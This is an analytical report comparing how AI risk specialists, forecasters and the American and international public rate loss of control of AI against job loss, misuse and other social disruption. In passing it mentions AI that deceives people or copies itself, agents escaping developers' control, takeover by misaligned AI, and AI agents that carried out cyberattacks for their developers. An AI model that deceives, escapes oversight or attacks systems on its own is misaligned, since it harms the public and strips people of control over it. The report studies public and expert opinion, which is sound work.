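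Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly chosen texts. Three, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 of them reached the final part of the survey. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. It would be better to teach the arguments to randomly chosen sceptical researchers over several weeks and then compare their estimates with those of colleagues who had not taken the course.

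## How risk specialists and forecasters rate the two risks

Two recent projects surveyed people who study AI's dangers for a living or have a record of accurate forecasts, which is true of few AI researchers. In late 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 dangers on a single scale of harm. In May and June 2026, a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of outcomes ranging from an accident that kills 50 people to the death of a tenth of humanity. Assuming sensible precautions, the specialists considered misaligned AI and unemployment about equally likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. However, their threshold for a catastrophe was low enough that a year of mass layoffs among software engineers could meet it.

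### Three rounds of questions

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity helps experts respond to good arguments rather than defer to famous colleagues. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed at least two years' professional experience or three substantial research contributions in the field. They came from 37 countries, but mostly from Europe and North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

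The 24 risks came from a catalogue that members of the team had helped compile from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI whose decisions nobody can explain. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, 15 points for "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance of catastrophe.

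| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale also covered eight other kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told respondents to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk that killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic if it cost $100 billion. The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10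 billion but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have had different measures in mind, such as new liability laws or better safety testing.

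### The odds of a catastrophe by 2030

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
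| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

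The dangerous capabilities category covers AI that can deceive people, hack computers, help build weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned AI or an accident. Its 21.5% should therefore not be counted as fear of loss of control. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers only misuse, where people use AI to do harm. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a virus could belong in either category.

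MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into a single figure, because the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 referred to the same possible event, such as an attack that shut down a continent's power grid, the chance would be 10%.

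### Misaligned AI and unemployment

Two of the 24 categories allow a more direct comparison of loss of control with social disruption. One is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which the study calls misalignment. The other is increased inequality and worse employment, including the loss of jobs to automation.

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts estimated a 9% chance that misalignment would cause a catastrophe by 2030 and an 11% chance that inequality and unemployment would. The difference is too small to show that specialists consider one risk more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe, especially since different experts rated each risk. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 66 in inequality and unemployment.

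Without mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment was about 17%, eight points higher than with them. Saeri and colleagues show the figure for inequality and unemployment without mitigations only in a chart, but they report that the largest reductions, of eight to ten points, were for other risks. The figure for inequality and unemployment was therefore probably between 11% and 19%, so it could be higher or lower than the one for misalignment.

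The experts may have thought that misalignment was easier to reduce. Developers can test a model for deception before releasing it, but no such test would stop companies from replacing their staff. One expert described inequality as "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Saeri and colleagues caution that the study's design can't confirm this explanation, because a risk that starts higher also has more room to fall.

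Two risks can be similarly likely but differ in how much harm they would do. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic. But the expert thought this could happen even in a future that went well for society overall. The engineers would suffer, but most could find other work, and the government could support them in the meantime.

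The top level of the scale also includes every worse outcome, up to "existential threat to humanity", so a loss of $100 billion and human extinction receive the same score. People who rank loss of control first do so largely because they think it could be irreversible, and the study can't show whether the experts agree. An expert could give both risks a 10% chance of catastrophe while expecting expensive layoffs from social disruption and billions of deaths from loss of control.

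The experts disagreed most about the chances of the worst outcomes. They had no past disasters to estimate a rate from for misalignment and some other risks. Some of those who rated misalignment argued that AI systems have no real goals and that any harm would reflect human values built into the model. Others doubted that pragmatic mitigations would help much, because nobody has a general theory of how goals emerge in AI systems.

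### What the specialists worry about most

The study also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. For this question, they could choose from the whole list, including risks outside their expertise. Their answers varied widely.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
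| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% (3 ÷ 24). The most popular choice received only about twice that share. Neither misalignment nor unemployment made the top five. "Loss of consensus reality" means that people see so much personalized misinformation that they no longer agree on basic facts. This risk is closely related to disinformation, and as many as 43.7% of the experts may have chosen at least one of the two.

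Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest the experts may have been thinking of prominent risks outside their own field, or of harms that the severity scale didn't capture well. Specialists might also worry about a harm because it is already happening, since a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is easier to picture than a collapse of the financial system.

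### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's ninth survey, which covered catastrophic risks and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel's median expert expects AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

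Most forecasters had accidents and attacks in mind. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Military systems that use AI came next. An AI agent that escaped its developers' control could cause such an event, but so could a faulty update to the software that runs a railway.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, giving separate answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

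| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes rapid progress as increasing the risk about fivefold, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high. Forecasters on both sides of the debate reasoned that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models,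 but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, compared with roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a larger share argued that AI is becoming involved in every other threat. For example, an engineered pandemic might count as AI-related because its makers had used a chatbot. Forecasters who gave AI a smaller share thought that other threats could still kill on that scale without AI.

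Like the specialists' figures, the forecasts don't measure how much of this risk comes from loss of control. A war between states with AI weapons could kill a tenth of humanity even if humans kept control of the weapons. People could also permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying, and the forecasts wouldn't count that.

### Democracy and cybercrime

The panel also made forecasts about social disruption. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Those eight are the United States, Germany, Japan,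 the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

This forecast is hard to assign to one of the two concerns. Politicians who use AI to suppress opposition disrupt politics while still controlling the AI, but it could be an existential catastrophe if they made their rule permanent.

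Forecasts for cybercrime were more modest. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected annual losses to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalized messages to make fraud more common.

Even at the 2025 rate, five years of losses would total $105 billion, more than the specialists' threshold for a catastrophe. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, and the specialists may not have added up losses from many separate crimes. But at least one did reason this way about AI misinformation, doubting that anyone could keep its cost below $100 billion over five years.

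People can soon check the cybercrime forecasts. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion in reported losses with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. An accurate forecast would be a reason to trust the panel on fraud, but it would be much weaker evidence that the panel is right about the chance of a tenth of humanity dying.

### People who work on existential risk

People who work on existential risk professionally give the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

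The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include other causes, such as nuclear war. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. Another would not have used "disempowerment" for a future in which AI systems were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence.

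The survey also asked which problems should receive more or less of the field's resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards giving less to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Because the question was about changes to existing resources, someone could consider misaligned AI the greater threat and still favour this shift if they believed the field had neglected the other problem.

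The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, brought specialists and superforecasters together to see whether they could change one another's minds. Participants made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, exchanged arguments and then revised their answers. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer together on AI. The median AI specialist gave a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, which is the estimate Saeri and colleagues cite, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

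### How much depends on the threshold, and how much on who answers

The table below compares the estimates. For the panel's tenth-of-humanity forecasts, the lower figure is for slow progress and the higher one for rapid progress.

| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Risk specialists, 2025 | 21.5% | | |
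| An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Panel experts, 2026 | | 62% | |
| The same | Panel superforecasters, 2026 | | 70% | |
| AI-related death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Panel experts, 2026 | 0.08–1% | 1–5% | 2–10% |
| The same | Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | | 12% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | | 2.1% |
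| Human extinction caused by AI | Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | | | 3% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | | | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | AI safety leaders, 2026 | | | 25% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the specialists' threshold of one million deaths. The panel's forecasts show how much such a difference matters. The same experts gave a 62% chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 1% to 5% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date. In their view, the more extreme outcome was 12 to 62 times less likely.

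Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters than about larger ones. The panel's superforecasters considered the 50-death event slightly more likely than its experts did, so they are not simply dismissive of AI's dangers. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists' estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate. For 2030, it was 35 times as high, although both groups' estimates for that year were below 1%.

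The risk specialists' 21.5% and the panel's 1% or less for 2030 come from different groups of people and use different thresholds. A rough comparison at a more similar threshold suggests that the threshold explains most of the gap. Multiplying the panel experts' 62% by their 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031 gives about 16%, which isn't far below 21.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel's question required only 50 deaths but asked about a single event, while the risk specialists could also count damage to democracy or privacy.

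Selection probably had more effect on the AI safety leaders' estimate of 25%. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with or without a 100-year limit. The safety leaders considered a very similar outcome. Their question also covered causes other than AI, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a fivefold gap.

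People who think the risk is negligible rarely devote their careers to it, so a meeting of safety leaders was likely to produce a high estimate. The risk specialists may have had a similar bias, since some volunteered for the study and all rated the severity of risks in their own fields. This doesn't prove that either group is wrong, because specialists may also worry more than others do because they know the evidence better.

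## Which risk the public fears more

National polls avoid much of the selection problem that affects surveys of AI specialists, because pollsters recruit people whether or not they care about AI. Polls that asked the same Americans about both risks have generally found at least as much worry about social disruption as about loss of control, but the gap varies widely. In one poll, job loss was 37 percentage points ahead of AI "going rogue". In another, about as many people wanted the government to keep AI under human control as wanted it to protect workers. Much of the variation probably comes from how pollsters described the two risks.

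### Anthropic's list of 20 harms

The largest of these polls is the Public Record, a survey series that Anthropic (2026) launched to track Americans' views on AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they chose "somewhat worried", the second-lowest rating, or higher.

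Job loss worried the most people, at 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency", or relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). No other harm worried a majority. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, a rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%. More people worried about misuse, whether criminal use, surveillance or terrorism.

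Job loss was the top fear in every state, from 57% of people in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). The 37-point gap between job loss and rogue AI is too large to be due to chance, since the national margin of error is 0.6 points.

The descriptions of the two harms could explain part of it, though. Job loss can mean anything from a few redundancies to mass unemployment, whereas the destruction of civilization is the most extreme form of loss of control. Someone who expects AI agents that nobody can shut down, but doesn't expect them to end civilization, might not be among the 27%.

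Respondents could mark as many harms as they liked, so those who chose job loss could also choose rogue AI. But the percentages show only how many people worry about each harm, not how strongly, because the threshold for "worried" was low and someone slightly uneasy about job losses counted as much as someone terrified of them.

Anthropic commissioned the survey and published the results itself, and it has conflicting interests in which risk the public fears more. Its head, Dario Amodei, warns about loss of control, and a public that shared his fear might support his proposals. But the company also sells software that employers could use to replace staff, and job loss ranked first among the public's fears. Anthropic published other unwelcome results, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Self-interest is easier to see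 in the survey report's conclusion, which uses the findings to promote Anthropic's policy proposals.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

A poll from the following autumn found much more concern about extreme outcomes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all".

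People can be concerned about a possible threat without expecting it to happen. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned and tell the other pollster that extinction was unlikely.

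The 73% also includes people who worry more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity". Another 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Those who didn't choose misuse could account for at most 47 of the 73 points, so at least 26% of Americans were concerned about human survival but worried more about what people do with AI. They may have had an engineered pandemic in mind, for example.

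The question behind the 52% and 33% compared misuse with loss of control, so the figures don't show that Americans fear social disruption more than loss of control. An employer who replaces her staff with AI isn't trying to harm humanity, so a respondent who mainly feared unemployment had no obvious answer to give. Misuse and social disruption overlap, since both include deepfakes and scams, but there is no way to tell how many of the 52% had those in mind.

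An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, published in March 2026, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. This is similar to the 73% concerned about human survival, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because different people answered and the March poll measured what they expected rather than what worried them. A retired engineer, for example, might expect AI to cut many jobs without worrying about it.

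### Jobs or human control

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, comes closest to comparing the two risks directly. Asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, voters leaned towards the economy. The essay gives no percentages, so the lead could be small. In the same research, job displacement was voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they could trust and rely on the models.

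The Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about government priorities instead. They interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). NORC recruits its panel by random selection, so the sample is more likely to resemble the country than a panel of volunteers would be.

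About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. If both shares were exactly 80%, at least 60% of adults must have given both answers (80 + 80 − 100). Most Democrats and Republicans agreed on both priorities.

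Only about half of respondents rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, so they were not simply calling everything important. Most Americans, then, rank both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control above winning a technological race, and they don't seem to see those two goals as conflicting.

But people may want AI kept under control even if they think losing control of it is very unlikely, just as they may want the government to inspect nuclear power stations without expecting a meltdown. "Human control" is also vague. A patient who wants a doctor, rather than software, to choose her treatment could call human control extremely important without having imagined an AI system that resists being switched off. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that for workers, control is partly about their own careers and who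 benefits from their work.

People also don't always separate the two concerns. Fortune quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who named job losses, including his own, as his top concern and pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He then mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about machines that try to wipe out humanity, and said people relate to it.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 also found the two concerns similarly common. It surveyed 4,446 adults online over six days (Davis, 2025, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*). Futurism, a technology news site, reports that 71% were worried that AI would put large parts of the workforce permanently out of a job, and that 67% believed AI would have consequences beyond our control. At least 38% therefore gave both answers. However, "consequences beyond our control" might mean a rogue AI or economic changes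 that no government can manage. Respondents could also believe that such consequences will come without worrying about them.

Clearer Thinking asked people in the United States how worried they were about 16 issues, and described loss of control less dramatically than Anthropic did. The issues included superintelligence and "ceding of more and more control to AIs", with the example of AI making major decisions that affect millions of people. Both fell in a group of twelve concerns with similar scores, below misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The suffering of AI systems came last, well behind everything else. The samples and scales differ too much for a firm comparison, but rogue AI may have come last in Anthropic's survey partly because its wording included the destruction of civilization.

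### Outside the United States

The best international evidence on both concerns comes from a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Slightly more than a third of respondents named AI development as one of their main worries for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security. Job loss, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears about AI. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", so fear of losing control extends beyond the United States and beyond specialists.

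The American results look much like Anthropic's. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico article, reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss topped Americans' concerns. Among Americans, 31% thought AI would make society better and 40% thought it would make society worse.

The poll also found a large gap between richer and poorer countries on whether AI would improve society. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and new opportunities. People in richer countries worry more about losing office and entry-level jobs, which make up a larger part of their economies.

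Wealth isn't the whole explanation. Singapore is one of the richest countries, yet Dahlkamp reports a widespread and persistent belief there that AI will benefit society. Another possible reason is how much people already use AI. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, while in India, China and Nigeria more than 80% did.

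Anthropic's survey found a similar pattern among individuals. Of the Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. Using AI may reassure people by showing them what it can't do, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. The share who worried about job loss was nearly ten percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

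The gap between countries is about general mood rather than how people rank the two risks. For example, 30% of people in one country might fear unemployment and 20% loss of control, while in another the figures might be 70% and 60%. People in the second country would be much more worried, but unemployment would rank first by ten points in both. The published summaries of the Public First poll don't show whether richer and poorer countries rank the two fears differently.

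European polls include more findings about work. YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that majorities in most of them expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. People in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States were more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. All nine countries are rich, so this difference is another sign that national income alone doesn't determine attitudes.

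Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services make 62% of Britons nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed the British public, young people, university students and employers from 16 to 29 April 2026. King's College London reports that fear about AI's effect on jobs and society was widespread, but that people were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. A British teacher who feels secure in her own job may therefore still rank job losses as the top risk because she expects them to hurt other people.

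None of these European results compares unemployment with loss of control, and much of the world has even less evidence. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by an AI governance research centre, focuses on surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom and warns against generalizing to other regions. Public First found that both fears are common in a mixed group of countries, but that isn't enough to say which people fear more worldwide.

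### Comparing the questions

The table sets out what the main American polls asked.

| Poll | Social disruption or misuse | Loss of control, or the nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 71% worried about permanent job losses on a large scale | 67% believed AI would have consequences beyond our control |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 64% at least "somewhat worried" about job loss | 27% at least "somewhat worried" about a rogue AI destroying civilization |
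| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 52% more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity | 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% called protecting workers very or extremely important | About 80% called human control of AI very or extremely important |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the same people answered both of a row's questions. For example, Anthropic's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% ten months later both measure fear of an AI catastrophe, but the questions differed. Anthropic named one cause, a rogue AI, while Quinnipiac asked about any threat that future AI might pose to human survival. Some of the difference may reflect a real rise in fear, since developers reported cyberattacks by their own AI agents between the two surveys, but measuring that rise would require repeating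 a question with the same wording.

None of the four polls found clearly more concern about loss of control than about the harm in the other column. Anthropic and Quinnipiac both found that Americans worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own, even though they asked in different ways and almost a year apart. Among AI researchers in the University College London survey, worries about what people do with AI were also more common than worries about AI escaping human control.

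It is much less clear how people would rank equally severe versions of job loss and loss of control. The gap was 37 points when Anthropic compared job loss of any size with the end of civilization, but only four when Reuters and Ipsos compared permanent mass job loss with vaguer consequences beyond our control. Pollsters could test this more fairly by asking the same people how worried they are that AI will leave half of all workers permanently unemployed, and how worried they are that AI systems nobody can switch off will run half the economy.

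## How public worry changed in 2026 and how much it affects voting

Americans became more afraid for their jobs between 2025 and 2026. It is harder to tell whether they also became more afraid of losing control of AI. People inside the leading AI companies warned in September 2026 that the technology could kill everyone, but in a poll a few months earlier, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

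### What repeated questions show

Pollsters rarely repeat questions about AI in the same words because most surveys are one-off, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026).

Comparing results from different pollsters can be badly misleading. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The two pollsters more likely reached different kinds of people than recorded a real fall in worry, given that the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown during that period.

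Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its latest survey, from 22 to 28 June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with figures from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

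| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the national increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The national share has stayed flat since then, but between 2023 and 2026 the share rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

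Pew's question also misses some increases in worry. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times.

Expectations about jobs, by contrast, kept getting worse. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a faster rise on a repeated question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

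People can expect fewer jobs in the country without fearing for their own, and Gallup has long asked workers about this more personal fear. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The share was 22% in 2023, according to Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), so it dipped slightly before rising. Gallup asks about technology in general, so a warehouse worker might be thinking of robots. But since the wording has stayed the same, AI is the most likely reason for the recent jump.

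Younger workers are more worried here too. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, puts the share at 34% among people aged 18 to 44 and 19% among those 45 and over. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August. If this survey and the previous year's each included about 600 people with jobs, chance alone could produce a change of up to five points, so the seven-point rise is probably real.

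General opinions of AI are less clearly at a new low. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up eight points from 2025 but about the same as the 40% recorded in 2023. Semafor reports that nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good.

### Fear that AI will end humanity

None of those questions mentions loss of control, but one that YouGov has asked repeatedly comes closer. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of those, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. A smaller poll that month changed the preceding questions, in case they had alarmed people, and the total was again 46%.

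The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If a quarter of adults are liberals, the increase among them would by itself raise the national figure by about five points (0.25 × 19 ≈ 5).

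A third YouGov poll, in March 2026, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46% from 2023 because this question, unlike the earlier one, didn't name AI.

Fear of extinction and general unease about AI can also vary with age in opposite directions. In YouGov's smaller 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65. In Pew's survey that year, 42% of the younger group were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 61% of the older group. Someone might enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what later systems could do. Pew's flat national figure since 2023 is therefore poor evidence that fear of losing control has stayed flat.

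Even YouGov's question doesn't isolate loss of control, because it also covers misuse.

### After the warnings of September 2026

The main warnings that month came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

Several pollsters questioned Americans within days. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Twenty-two percent thought the risk was very small or non-existent, and 26% dismissed the AI leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt.

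In a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a concern close to loss of control. But they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

These results show that fear was widespread after the warnings, but not that the warnings increased it, because neither poll repeats a known earlier question. In May, for example, CBS News (2026) asked Americans about AI's effect on jobs and about AI companies' motives. It found that 78% thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. There is also no known earlier figure to compare with the 73% whom the Quinnipiac University Poll found concerned about human survival at the end of September.

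YouGov has the best evidence of a recent rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the results of a poll from 18 to 21 September that asked how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain that month. But people who call AI's risks very serious may be thinking of their jobs, so a rise in that answer could reflect more fear of unemployment, loss of control, or both.

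The rise among liberals between 2023 and 2026 is more specific, but most of it could have happened long before September. Developers had also disclosed cyberattacks by their own AI agents that summer, which could have frightened people even without Coxon's or Amodei's warnings. The warnings plausibly made Americans more afraid of losing control of AI, but the published polls don't establish that they did.

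The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked its panel the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). Both rounds came before the warnings, so asking the same people those questions again would allow a proper comparison of before and after.

### Why so few voters put AI first

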